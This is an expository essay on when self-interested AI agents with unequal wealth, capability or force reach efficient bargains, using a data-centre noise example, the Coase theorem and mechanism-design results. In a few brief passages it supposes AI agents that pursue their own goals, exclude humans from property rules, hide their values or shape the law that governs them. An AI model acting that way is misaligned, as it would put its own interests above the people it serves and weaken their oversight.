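# Efficient bargaining among self-interested AI agents with unequal power

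## What efficient bargaining means and which kinds of power can be unequal

Bargaining is efficient when it ends in an outcome that no alternative could improve for one party without making another worse off. Economists and lawyers have long asked when people and firms reach such outcomes by private agreement. The same question now applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that act and make agreements in pursuit of a goal. Some bargain for a principal, the person or organisation they represent. Others might come to pursue goals of their own. Both kinds are self-interested in that they take the other side's losses into account only so far as those losses affect what they can get.

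This section asks when self-interested agents under the same law reach efficient deals, whether they need a rough balance of power to do so, and whether the weak get a share or the strong leave them out. Power is roughly balanced when no party can override the others without losing much itself. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. For example, a deal can be efficient and give one party almost nothing, and a group can bargain efficiently among its own members after taking what outsiders held.

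Some writers on AI expect law and trade to work across very large gaps in ability, because strong agents also profit from secure property and an attempt to seize everything might fail. Krier, who works at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, holds a related view. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes a society in which everyone has an AI advocate and private deals replace much regulation. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, an online essay on AI smarter than humans, argues, however, that strong AIs could keep property rules among themselves and leave humans out.

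The word "agent" has two uses here. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on digital markets, uses it only for autonomous systems that act "on behalf of human principals". Computer scientists don't require a principal. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, quotes a textbook definition of an agent as a program that operates autonomously, persists over time, adapts, and creates and pursues goals. The difference affects who is richer after a deal. If a household's agent wins a good price, the household keeps the money, whereas an agent with its own goal spends the money on that goal.

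### The data centre and its neighbour

Suppose agent F runs a data centre and gains 100 if its machines work through the night. Agent W, a neighbour, loses 60 from the noise. All figures are sums of money, and a quiet night counts as zero for both agents.

The example is based on a dispute discussed in *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960). A London confectioner had used mortars in the same spot for decades when the doctor next door built a consulting room against his kitchen. The noise kept the doctor from listening to his patients' chests, so he sued and won. Coase pointed out that the harm runs both ways, since stopping the noise would harm the confectioner. Efficiency depends on which harm is larger.

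The noisy night is efficient for F and W because F gains 100 and W loses only 60. If W instead ran a sleep clinic and lost 140 on a noisy night, the quiet night would be efficient, because W would lose more from the noise than F would gain.

Because F and W can pay each other, checking whether someone can be made better off and no one worse off comes down to comparing totals. If W's loss from the noise is 60, a quiet night is not efficient, because F could offer W 80 to put up with the noise. F would keep 20 and W would come out 20 ahead, so both would prefer this to quiet. If W's loss is 140, no such offer exists, because W would want at least 140 and F would pay at most 100. More generally, in the 60 case, a payment of *p* from F to W leaves F with 100 − *p* and W with *p* − 60, which add up to 40 whatever *p* is.

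A payment of 61 is therefore as efficient as a payment of 99. No payment at all is also as efficient, even though it leaves W 60 worse off than on a quiet night. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) call an allocation efficient if no further change would benefit the winners so much that they could compensate the losers and still be better off. The test does not require the winners to actually pay that compensation.

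Who pays depends on the law. An entitlement is a legal right that others may take over only with its holder's consent. If W is entitled to quiet and the two make no deal, the night is quiet and each gets zero. If F is instead entitled to make noise, then without a deal F runs the machines and W bears the loss. The disagreement point is what each party gets without a deal, and the surplus is the total gain a deal creates over that point.

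| W's loss from noise | Holder of the entitlement | Disagreement point (F, W) | Efficient outcome | Surplus from a deal | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | W, to quiet | 0, 0 | Noise | 40 | F pays W between 60 and 100 |
| 60 | F, to noise | 100, −60 | Noise | 0 | None |
| 140 | W, to quiet | 0, 0 | Quiet | 0 | None |
| 140 | F, to noise | 100, −140 | Quiet | 40 | W pays F between 100 and 140 |

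The efficient outcome depends only on the size of W's loss. The core of the Coase theorem is the claim that bargaining would reach this outcome under either entitlement when transaction costs are low. But the entitlement does affect how much money each side ends up with. When W's loss is 60, moving the entitlement from W to F costs W the whole payment that F would otherwise have made, between 60 and 100 a night. Krier accepts this for his own scheme. He writes that bargaining between AI agents would work from either starting right, but that the starting right decides who ends up richer, so he treats it as a constitutional choice.

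An outside option, which is easy to confuse with the disagreement point, is the best alternative a party can take by leaving the negotiation. Muthoo (2009), in *Outside Options*, gives the example of an economist who bargains over pay with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. The economist can accept that offer only by ending the talks, so it differs from any income received during them. F would have an outside option if it could move the night's work to another site. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, objected to the habit of treating outside options as the disagreement point. In their analysis, an outside option changes the deal only if a bargainer would really leave to take it, and that prediction did well in their experiment.

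### What a shared legal framework supplies

Every row of the table applies only if the entitlement holds. For that, someone must have decided whether the night belongs to F or to W, and someone must enforce the decision.

Coase states that parties cannot transfer and recombine rights on a market until the law has settled who initially holds them. If nobody knows whether F may make noise, F cannot tell whether to pay W or to ask W for money. Calabresi and Melamed regard choosing between conflicting claims as the most basic thing that law does, and they write that without this choice "whoever is stronger or shrewder will win".

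The decision also needs penalties for taking. In their example, Taney owns a cabbage patch, and Marshall, who is bigger, will take a cabbage unless the state steps in. Common ownership needs enforcement too. If the rule is that everyone shares the cabbages, and Marshall grew them and refuses to let Taney have any, Taney needs the state just as much as he did when he owned the patch.

The size of the penalty also matters. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish several ways to protect a right. Under a property rule, which protects the entitlement in the F and W example, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take the right by paying a price that a court or other public body sets. Under a rule of inalienability, the holder may not sell the right at all. Suppose a court values W's quiet at 50. Under a liability rule, F runs the machines,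 pays 50 and keeps 50. W loses 60 and is left 10 worse off, because it cannot hold out for a higher price. If the fine for breaking a property rule were also 50, F would have much the same incentive to run the machines without W's consent, and W might not receive the money. A penalty therefore protects W's veto only if it exceeds F's gain from running the machines.

Finally, the parties need contracts that a court will enforce. Krier's example is a delivery truck whose AI agent agrees to pay residents for the diesel fumes it emits on their street. If the company refuses to pay, the residents need a neutral arbiter with the power to make it pay. He expects automated escrow and reputation systems to handle many small cases, but he calls providing courts a non-negotiable role for the state.

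AI agents complicate this picture because they may also shape the law. Kolt expects them to obey or break rules, use contracts and courts for their own ends, and help write, interpret and administer the law. As long as F and W only sign contracts and go to court, the framework is independent of their bargain. If agents like F also draft the noise code or decide cases under it, a strong agent may influence the rules that set its own disagreement point.

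### Wealth, capability and force

One agent can be more powerful than another in at least three ways, and in the data-centre example each affects a different part of the bargain.

Wealth is what an agent can pay. The sleep clinic from the earlier example loses 140 on a noisy night. If F holds the entitlement to noise, the clinic should buy silence for something over 100. But if the clinic has only 80, F will refuse the offer and the noise will continue. The comparison of totals depended on both sides being able to pay, and here the clinic cannot. A lender might cover the shortfall if quiet nights earn the clinic enough to repay the loan. If the loss is in comfort or health, the clinic may not be able to get a loan.

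The noisy night still passes the basic test of efficiency, because W can't afford any payment that would leave both better off. More generally, Calabresi and Melamed argue that what a person will pay for silence depends partly on how rich that person is, so each distribution of wealth has its own efficient allocation. Wealth also affects sellers. In Krier's example, a poor farmer sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now.

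Capability is how well an agent bargains, meaning how quickly it finds a deal, how accurately it guesses the other side's limits, and how well it hides its own. If W's loss is again 60 and W holds the entitlement to quiet, both sides can accept any payment from F between 60 and 100. A skilled F might settle at 62 where a clumsy one pays 95, but the night is noisy in both cases.

Coase made the same point with an example about cattle and crops. A strip of land would grow a crop worth $10 at a cost of $11, so a farmer with no neighbours would leave it bare. If cattle next door would trample the whole crop and the law made their owner pay for the damage, the farmer would lose $1 by planting the strip and the cattle-raiser would lose $10. Both would do better if the strip stayed bare, so the farmer can expect a payment for not planting it. Coase wrote that the size of the payment would depend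 on the shrewdness of the two as bargainers. Their shrewdness affects how income is divided between them, but not whether the strip is planted.

A capability gap is a difference in skill between the AI models that bargain for two parties. It does not worry Krier much. He observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's and expects AI agents to become just as cheap, though he proposes that governments or charities provide basic agents to people who cannot afford one. The phone comparison seems weaker than he suggests, because people do not usually use their phones against each other, whereas in a negotiation even a small difference in skill could shift money from one party to the other.

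Force is the ability to take or destroy what another holds, regardless of the law. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy that runs only on force. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one. In the simplest example, there are as many houses as agents, and each agent can use only one. The strongest agent takes its favourite house, the next strongest takes the best of the rest, and so on until the weakest gets the last one. This allocation is efficient, even though nobody consented to it. Giving the weakest agent a house it prefers would mean moving out a stronger agent, who chose that house over everything still available and would now be worse off.

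The result assumes that taking uses up no resources, although real conflict does. The model also ignores the effort that agents put into production or into building up their strength. Rubinstein says he is not recommending the jungle, and the exercise is partly aimed at economists who treat efficiency as a strong argument for markets. In a companion example, a chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, while merchants own different amounts of gold and want only houses. The richest merchant gets first pick, just as the strongest agent did in the jungle. If the richest merchants are also the strongest, trade and coercion put the same people in the same houses, and the main difference is that the chief receives gold under trade.

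Force changes the disagreement point. Suppose W holds the entitlement to quiet and loses 60 from noise, but F can defy the courts at almost no cost. Without a deal, the night is noisy, F gains 100 and W loses 60, as if the law had given the right to F. F therefore has no reason to pay W. If W is the sleep clinic, it may have to offer F more than 100 a night for quiet that the law already grants it, and it will get that quiet only if F keeps its word.

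## How secure rights and cheap negotiation lead to efficient deals

Now suppose that F cannot defy the courts, so whoever holds the right to the night keeps it until they choose to sell. Suppose also that F and W know each other's gains and losses and can negotiate at no cost. According to the Coase theorem, they will then agree on the efficient night. *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) separates this efficiency claim from a stronger claim, called invariance, that the night will be the same whichever side held the right at the start.

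### The same night under either right

As in the earlier table, the machines run when W loses 60 and stay off when W loses 140, regardless of who holds the right. F pays W to run them only if W holds the right, and W pays F to keep them off only if F holds it.

F makes the same choice whether or not it has to pay for noise, for a reason Coase explained with the example of a cattle-raiser. The cattle-raiser is thinking of adding a third steer, which would trample another $3 of a neighbour's crops. If the law makes him pay for damage, adding the steer costs him $3 in compensation. If it doesn't, the neighbour would pay him up to $3 not to add the steer, and he gives up that money by adding it. The steer therefore costs him the same under either law, so he keeps the same number of cattle.

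Deryugina and colleagues set out a short proof that also covers intermediate levels of noise. Let *h* be the amount of noise, *f(h)* what F gains from it and *w(h)* what W gets, which is negative when noise hurts. Suppose W makes a single offer that F can only accept or refuse. If W holds the right to quiet, F gets *f(0)* without a deal, so W can charge F everything above that. W ends up with

*w(h) + f(h) − f(0)*.

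If F holds the right, it would choose the level *h\** that suits it best. W must leave F at least *f(h\*)*, and ends up with

*w(h) + f(h) − f(h\*)*.

W chooses *h* to make its own result as large as possible. The subtracted term is a fixed number in both formulas, so W picks the level of noise that maximises the total, *w(h) + f(h)*. That level is the efficient one. In the data-centre example, *f* is 100 on a noisy night and 0 on a quiet one, which gives these results:

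| W's loss from noise | Holder of the right | W's result with noise | W's result with quiet | W's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | W | 40 | 0 | Noise |
| 60 | F | −60 | −100 | Noise |
| 140 | W | −40 | 0 | Quiet |
| 140 | F | −140 | −100 | Quiet |

Moving the right from W to F costs W 100 in both versions, but W's choice stays the same.

### Why the parties need not be equally strong

The theorem does not require equal bargaining power. In the proof, W has all of it, since F can only accept or refuse W's offer. If F made the offer instead, it would pay W barely more than 60 for a noisy night rather than 100, and the machines would still run. A party that expects to take the whole surplus has good reason to make it as large as it can.

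Coase considered one way a party might abuse a strong position. A cattle-raiser could enlarge his herd just so that his neighbour would pay him to shrink it. F could likewise install noisy fans it doesn't need. Coase replied that such manoeuvres come before the agreement and do not change the size of the herd the cattle-raiser ends up keeping. The same seems true of the final level of noise, but the money F spends on the fans is still wasted.

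Unequal power may do more damage when one strong party deals with many weaker ones. In 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after residents raised health concerns about fly ash from its power plant. It paid well above market value, after the town's lawyers had threatened to sue. Deryugina and colleagues warn that such buy-outs need not be efficient, because the polluter is the only buyer. A sole buyer that has to offer everyone the same price may hold the price down and buy too few houses. If it knew each owner's lowest price and could make separate offers, it would have no reason to buy too few. The inefficiency therefore comes from inequality combined with limits on what the buyer knows or can offer.

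### What fails when a condition is missing

Experiments with people support the theorem when its conditions hold. In 1982 Hoffman and Spitzer gave one randomly chosen participant the right to pick how much money each player would receive. Another participant could offer part of their own earnings to change that choice. The experimenters enforced every contract and allowed no physical threats. According to Deryugina and colleagues, 89.5% of 114 decisions were efficient when everyone knew the payoffs and one person held the right. The rate was much lower when information was limited and two people held the right jointly. In a later version designed to distinguish efficient choices from merely fair ones, 97% of outcomes were efficient. But when little money is at stake, people tend to choose a fair split over the largest total.

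Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear who holds the right. Under the American law of nuisance, owners may enjoy their property without "unreasonable interference", but neighbours can disagree about what is unreasonable. Suppose W loses 60 and both sides believe the law favours them. F expects to pay nothing, and W expects at least 60. They may have to go to court before they can agree on a price. Deryugina and colleagues find that many disputes that look suitable for bargaining end up in court. Even technical terms can be disputed, and the US Supreme Court has had to decide what counts as "fill material" under environmental law.

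A clear right is worth little without enforcement. In the 140 version, suppose F holds the right and W pays 120 for a quiet night. If F can keep the money and start the machines at midnight, W will not pay, and the night will be noisy even though quiet is efficient. The theorem can therefore apply when one party is much stronger than the other, but only if courts can still make the stronger party keep its promises.

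Coase stressed that transaction costs must be low. These include the costs of finding the right people, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. Suppose these steps cost F and W 50 in total, and W loses 60 from noise. A deal to run the machines would gain them only 40 before these costs, so they won't make one. If W holds the right, the night is quiet and they miss that gain. If F holds it, the machines run and no deal is needed. Who holds the right now determines whether the machines run, as well as who is richer.

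Coase pointed out that there are other ways to deal with this besides bargaining. F could buy W's premises and decide about the noise as a single owner, or the government could set a noise rule. Sometimes it may be best to do nothing. All of these have costs, and he thought only detailed study of actual cases could show which was cheapest.

Transaction costs can also be high without stopping a deal. A French state-owned potash company dumped salts into the Rhine, which damaged farming and drinking water in the Netherlands. Under a 1972 agreement, four governments paid the company to pollute less. The Netherlands, as the victim, covered 34% of the cost and France covered 30%. The talks went so badly that at one point the Dutch recalled their ambassador, but the governments reached a deal.

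The last practical condition is that both sides know what the noise is worth to each other. If F cannot tell whether W loses 60 or 95, W has a reason to claim 95 and F has a reason to doubt it. They may then fail to agree even though many prices would suit them both.

### How poverty changes the efficient outcome

Invariance also requires that wealth does not change what someone would pay for quiet. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) credits the economist Leonid Hurwicz with showing that invariance depends on quasi-linear preferences. Under these preferences, a person's total satisfaction is *v(q) + m*, where *q* is the amount of quiet and *m* is money. An extra dollar then adds the same satisfaction whether the person is rich or poor, so the price they put on quiet doesn't depend on their wealth. This describes businesses fairly well, because they value quiet by the income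 it brings, but it describes households much less well.

Suppose W is a household with little money, and F still gains 100 from the noise. If the household holds the right to quiet, it might refuse to sell for less than 110, which is more than F would pay, so the night is quiet. If F holds the right to make noise, the household might be able to spare only 50 after paying its rent, so the night is noisy. Both outcomes are efficient because no payment could make both sides better off in either case. The outcomes differ because the right is itself a form of wealth, and the household is wealthier when it holds the right.

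Poverty can also lower a seller's price, as with the poor farmer in Krier's essay, so noise and pollution will tend to go where poor people live, even if everyone there consents. Krier observes that a multinational is more likely to pollute a Brazilian favela than the Hamptons. He attributes this to the difficulty of organising residents, which he thinks AI agents could remove by forming coalitions. That would help, but the price a coalition asked would still reflect its members' need for money.

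His fuller answer is to let agents negotiate in two ways. Willingness to pay would settle commercial questions, such as delivery routes, and equal votes would settle questions about community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood. This reduces the influence of wealth only on matters that go to a vote. Someone has to decide which matters those are, and some, such as a noisy data centre, could reasonably be treated as either commercial or community questions.

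People also tend to demand more money to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, even when wealth makes no difference. The proof above assumes that this tendency, called the endowment effect, is absent. Krier leaves open whether AI agents should correct for it or represent their principals as they are. An agent that faithfully reported its principal's prices would let both the endowment effect and the principal's poverty affect the negotiation. An agent told only to maximise money would avoid this, but it might sell a quiet night that its principal would rather have kept.

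### What AI agents might change

In 1960, Coase called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) described the theorem as a stepping stone towards studying economies in which transactions are costly. He also noted that economists like to use stock exchanges as examples of nearly perfect competition, although exchanges regulate in great detail what people may trade, when, and how they settle. He argued that fast trading would be impossible without those rules. If AI agents make bargaining very fast and cheap, they too might need more rules than people do now.

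*The Coasean Singularity?* builds on Coase's earlier work on why firms exist. It argues that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance very cheaply, and it counts these tasks among the main sources of transaction costs. People usually want to finish negotiating because their time is scarce. An agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it could hold many negotiations at once and begin them early, for example by asking in January 2026 about a rental for the summer of 2027. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is collapsing these costs. If the cost of a deal between F and W fell from 50 to 1, they would make the deal worth 40 that they had to abandon before.

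These are mostly forecasts, and a similar one has been wrong before. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, many economists expected the internet to remove price differences by making search easier, but large differences remained. Firms might also respond to AI shoppers by making their prices harder to compare.

Making it easier to act can also create congestion. When an AI system can write a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, employers may receive so many applications that they struggle to pick the right candidate. F could have the same problem if it offered to compensate its neighbours. Thousands of agents might file claims, and one person might pretend to be many residents. F would then have to check which claimants were real, which is also a transaction cost. The chapter predicts that platforms will respond with identity checks and small fees. Cloudflare, a company that manages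 traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for each visit. The chapter leaves it to future evidence whether markets will work better overall and who will receive the gains.

Krier's proposal relies most on easy bargaining. Each person's AI advocate would continuously announce prices for the harms that others might cause that person. In his example, a delivery truck would face a higher price on a street where a child has asthma, and its agent would either pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, everyone's agents would drop their prices to clear the road.

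The example of F and W shows the benefit of continuous prices. Suppose W loses 60 on most nights but 140 on the night before an important day. A permanent ban on noise wastes 40 on every ordinary night, and permanent permission wastes 40 on every night before an important day. If W's agent announces the correct price each evening, F runs the machines on ordinary nights and stops them before important days. A fixed rule could do this only if its drafters knew W's calendar.

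The state, which Krier calls a "framework guarantor", would provide courts and forbid acts whose harm nobody could sensibly price, such as releasing a pathogen. He would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. He also accepts that people will not invest if their property rights are always open to renegotiation, so he expects basic rights to stay fixed while rules on things like noise and parking remain flexible. But the noise rule may be F's most important right, since an owner might hesitate to build a data centre if the permission to run it at night could change at any time.

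### Agents that learn what a deal is worth

An AI agent may not know at first what noise or quiet is worth, even to its own side. Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, asked whether the theorem still holds if both parties must learn these values from experience. In their model, an upstream player, like F, affects a downstream player, like W, over many rounds. In each round, each player picks an action and receives a reward that varies randomly around an unknown average. The upstream player's reward depends only on its own action, while the downstream player's depends on both players' actions. The model's measure of success is regret, or how far the rewards fall short of the best possible.

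Without payments, the upstream player learns which action it likes best and keeps choosing it. If another action would give the two players a larger total reward, their combined loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Learning doesn't fix this, because the upstream player has no reason to care about harm to the downstream player.

The model lets the downstream player offer a payment for a particular action. The smallest payment that works equals what the upstream player loses by not taking its favourite action. To find it, the downstream player offers the same sum for a batch of rounds, watches how often the upstream player accepts, and raises or lowers the offer. Once it has an estimate for every action, it subtracts these payments from its own rewards and uses a standard learning method to decide which action to buy. Scheid and colleagues prove that the average loss per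 round then falls towards zero. Their "property rights" amount to permission to make binding payments, since the upstream player chooses its own action with or without them.

The guarantee may take a long time to become useful. For one common learning method, the total loss over *T* rounds grows no faster than about *T* to the power ¾, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Halving the guaranteed limit on the average loss per round therefore takes roughly sixteen times as many rounds. Scheid and colleagues ran their simulation for five million rounds, which would take more than 13,000 years at one deal a night, or about 58 days at one deal a second. Software agents that trade constantly might learn this way, but two neighbours could not.

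The downstream player also keeps the entire surplus, because it learns to offer the least that the other will accept. In the 140 version, W would end up paying F about 100 for quiet and keeping the gain of 40.

This result assumes that the upstream player accepts good offers most of the time once it has had a chance to learn, and a self-interested agent might well not do so. If F's agent realised that W was searching for its lowest price, it could refuse 110 for months to try to get W to offer 130. The model rules this out by limiting the upstream player's regret whenever the offers stay constant. It therefore covers agents that do not yet know their own values, but not agents that know them and hide them.

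## How private information and many parties block deals

An agent can often gain by keeping secret what a deal is worth to it, even though secrecy sometimes loses it the deal. Suppose W holds the right to quiet and loses 60 from a noisy night. F's gain from the noise is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100, and only F knows it. W names one price, which F accepts or refuses.

If W asks 60, it sells whenever F gains more than 60 but makes no profit. If it asks 80, it sells on only 20% of nights but makes 20 per sale, an average of 4 a night. At a price of *p*, W's average profit is (*p* − 60) × (100 − *p*)/100, which is highest at 80. F gains more than 60 on 40% of nights, but W sells on only 20% when it asks 80, so half of the efficient deals never happen.

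F can't fix this by telling W how much F would gain. If F admitted to gaining 100, W would charge 100, but if F claimed to gain only 65, W would have no reason to believe it.

The missing deals happen if F names the price and knows that W loses 60. F then offers just over 60 whenever it gains more than that, and keeps nearly the whole surplus. So efficiency can depend on who makes the offer when only one side has private information, but it may be impossible whoever makes the offer when both sides do.

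### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a single sale between one seller and one buyer. In the data-centre example, W is the seller, F is the buyer, and the object for sale is the right to decide about the night. The theorem has these conditions:

- Each side knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as random. The two values are independent, and each has a positive probability density across its whole range.
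- The two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance which side values the object more.
- Both sides are risk neutral, and an extra dollar is worth the same to them however much they have.
- Either side can stay out once it knows its own value, so each must expect not to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.

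The result covers every possible procedure because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask both sides privately for their values, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If one side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure, which is impossible in an equilibrium. So it is enough to show that no procedure in which honest reporting is an equilibrium is efficient.

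The theorem still applies to AI agents that exchange a million messages instead of two, because their exchange is still a procedure of this kind. It might not apply if the agents proved their values to each other, for example by letting each other inspect their accounts, because the values would no longer be private.

These conditions matter. If both sides knew that F's gain lay between 70 and 100 and W's loss between 20 and 60, a fixed price of 65 would suit both of them every night. Gaps within a range can also make efficient trade possible. In the earlier examples, W lost either 60 or 140 and F gained 100, so a fixed price of 80 would lead W to sell when it lost 60 and refuse when it lost 140. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a similar example, but point out that it fails once there is even a small chance of every value in between.

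The theorem also depends on its condition about money. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if wealth effects or their aversion to risk are large enough. The theorem may therefore fit an AI agent told to maximise expected money better than it fits the household the agent represents.

### What secrecy costs

Suppose F's gain *g* and W's loss *c* are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for 100 in money. Running the machines is efficient whenever *g* is larger than *c*, which happens on half of all nights. If they run only on those nights, the average surplus is 1/6, counting quiet nights as zero.

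An efficient procedure would have to pay out more than that to keep both sides honest. If both report truthfully, F gets its noisy night with probability *g*, the chance that W's loss is lower. An F with a slightly higher gain, *g* + *e*, could pretend to gain only *g*. It would get the night just as often for the same payment and end up *g* × *e* better off than an F whose gain really is *g*. The procedure must give it at least that much more for telling the truth. Adding up these steps from zero gives F a profit of at least *g*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values of *g*. For the same reason, W needs at least (1 − *c*)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they need an average of 1/3, but their deals create only 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6.

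Without a subsidy, F and W can do no better than play a simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had already analysed. Both name a price at the same time. If F's bid is at least as high as W's ask, F pays the average of the two. Otherwise there is no deal and the night stays quiet. In one equilibrium, W asks ⅔*c* + ¼ and F bids ⅔*g* + 1/12.

W's formula balances a higher price against lost sales. F's bids are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If W raises its ask *a* slightly, the price rises by half that amount for every bid above *a*, and these bids span a range of 3/4 − *a*. But W also loses the sales at bids close to *a*, each of which earned it *a* − *c*. The gain and the loss balance when (3/4 − *a*)/2 = *a* − *c*, and solving for *a* gives the formula. F's bid follows from the same reasoning with the roles reversed.

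With these strategies, the machines run only if F's gain exceeds W's loss by at least 1/4. If W loses 0.6, it asks for 0.65. An F that gains 1 bids 0.75, and they settle at 0.70. An F that gains 0.8 bids about 0.62, which is below W's ask, so the machines stay off even though running them would have created a surplus of 0.2.

The average surplus is 9/64, or 84% of the possible 1/6. F and W miss 7 out of every 16 efficient deals, but those are the deals with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy does better in this case, and several familiar ones do worse:

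| How the price is set | Machines run when | Average surplus | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values are known | *g* > *c* | 1/6 | 100% |
| Average of bid and ask | *g* ≥ *c* + ¼ | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of ½ | *c* < ½ < *g* | 1/8 | 75% |
| W names the price | *g* ≥ (1 + *c*)/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
| A broker maximises its own profit | *g* ≥ *c* + ½ | 1/12 | 50% |

A fixed price gives neither side a reason to lie about what the deal is worth to them. McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. If F and W can only deal through a broker, such as a platform on which AI agents trade, the broker earns most by blocking some deals that they would have made on their own.

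### Why balanced ownership helps

So far W has owned the whole right. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) asked what changes when the parties own an asset jointly. In their model, each owner privately knows what the whole asset is worth to it and has enough money to buy the others out. The owners' values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

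For F and W, joint ownership could mean that a lottery decides who controls the night unless they make a deal beforehand. F's share *r* is its chance of winning. Sharing helps because neither side knows whether it will buy or sell. A seller wants to exaggerate its value and a buyer wants to understate it, so an agent that could be either has less to gain from lying in one direction.

The earlier calculation extends to this case. If both are honest and the night goes to whoever values it more, an F with value *v* gets control with probability *v*, compared with *r* in the lottery. If *v* equals *r*, F expects on balance neither to buy nor to sell, and it needs no reward for honesty. For other values, adding up the small steps gives a required profit of (*v* − *r*)²/2, which averages [*r*³ + (1 − *r*)³]/6. W, with a share of 1 − *r*, needs the same, so together they need

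[*r*³ + (1 − *r*)³]/3.

The lottery gives control to someone who values it at 1/2 on average. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the surplus from a deal is again 1/6. An efficient deal is possible when the required amount is at most 1/6, which simplifies to *r*(1 − *r*) ≥ 1/6. F's share must therefore be between about 0.21 and 0.79.

| Shares of the two owners | Needed for honesty | Surplus available | Efficient deal possible? |
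|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.083 | 0.167 | Yes |
| 75% and 25% | 0.146 | 0.167 | Yes |
| 90% and 10% | 0.243 | 0.167 | No |
| 100% and 0% | 0.333 | 0.167 | No |

Cramton and colleagues also designed an auction that reaches the efficient result whenever any procedure can. With two equal owners, both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder takes the asset and pays the other the difference between the bids. When values are uniformly distributed, an owner with value *v* bids *v*²/2. If F's value is 0.9 and W's is 0.5, they bid 0.405 and 0.125. F gets the night and pays W 0.28, which is more than the 0.25 that W's half-chance in the lottery was worth to it. When shares are unequal, side-payments before the bidding compensate the larger owner.

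Each owner gains from this auction on average, but not every time. If W's value were 0.8, F would still win and would pay only 0.085, although W's half-chance was worth 0.4. W would then want to back out, so the auction needs an enforcer. More familiar auctions, in which only the winner pays, treat all owners alike. With two owners and uniformly distributed values, they work only if neither owns more than 57.7%.

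When a lottery will decide who owns a right, the parties have to make their deal before the draw. The US Federal Communications Commission once proposed to award mobile-phone licences by lottery, which in effect made every applicant an equal part-owner until the draw. Cramton and colleagues suggested that the applicants band together and settle ownership by auction first. After the draw, one applicant would own the whole licence, and even a right to resell would not guarantee that it reached whoever valued it most. An uncertain right therefore need not block a deal if both sides agree on the odds, but in legal disputes they often don't.

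*Optimal Structure and Dissolution of Partnerships* (2015) shows that equal shares are always optimal when the owners' values come from the same distribution, but that unequal shares are typically better when the distributions differ. *Asymmetric partnerships* (2012) shows that some division of ownership always permits an efficient deal between partners who differ, though it can be "extremely unequal". Pommey, in *Partnership Dissolution with Cash-Constrained Agents*, finds that an efficient deal is more likely to be feasible when the partners with little cash own more of the asset. Those partners then have less of it left to buy.

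All of this concerns the balance of ownership. The result would still hold if F were far stronger than W, as long as the courts upheld W's share. But if F could ignore the lottery and run its machines at will, it would bargain as if it were the sole owner, even if the law gave W half. Legal control can also matter. *Efficient Dissolution of Partnerships and the Structure of Control* examines assets whose value to each partner depends partly on what the others know. Two such partners cannot reach an efficient outcome if one has complete control.

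### When everyone must agree

Now suppose F wants to expand and each of its neighbours has the right to refuse. Each neighbour's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and F gains 90 for every neighbour. The average loss is 50, so with ten neighbours the expansion is almost certainly efficient. But if F offers each neighbour the full 90, each has only a 90% chance of accepting. The chance that all accept is 81% with two neighbours, 35% with ten and about 0.5% with fifty.

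F might do better by paying each neighbour according to their loss, but it would have to ask them what they lose. With fifty neighbours, a single inflated claim barely changes the total, so it is unlikely to stop the deal, and the claimant would keep all the extra money. Everyone therefore has a reason to claim close to 100. Fifty such claims total nearly 5,000, which is more than the 4,500 F gains. People who demand an inflated price because a project can't go ahead without them are called hold-outs.

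Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied groups that can accept a proposal only if every member agrees, where each member privately knows what the proposal is worth to them. They proved that if these values are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability that the group accepts an efficient proposal falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that accepting is efficient. Easier communication would not help, because members have reason to misreport their values.

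A large enough surplus can still overcome hold-outs. If F gained more than 100 per neighbour, it could pay everyone the maximum. This may be how American Electric Power bought out every homeowner in Cheshire.

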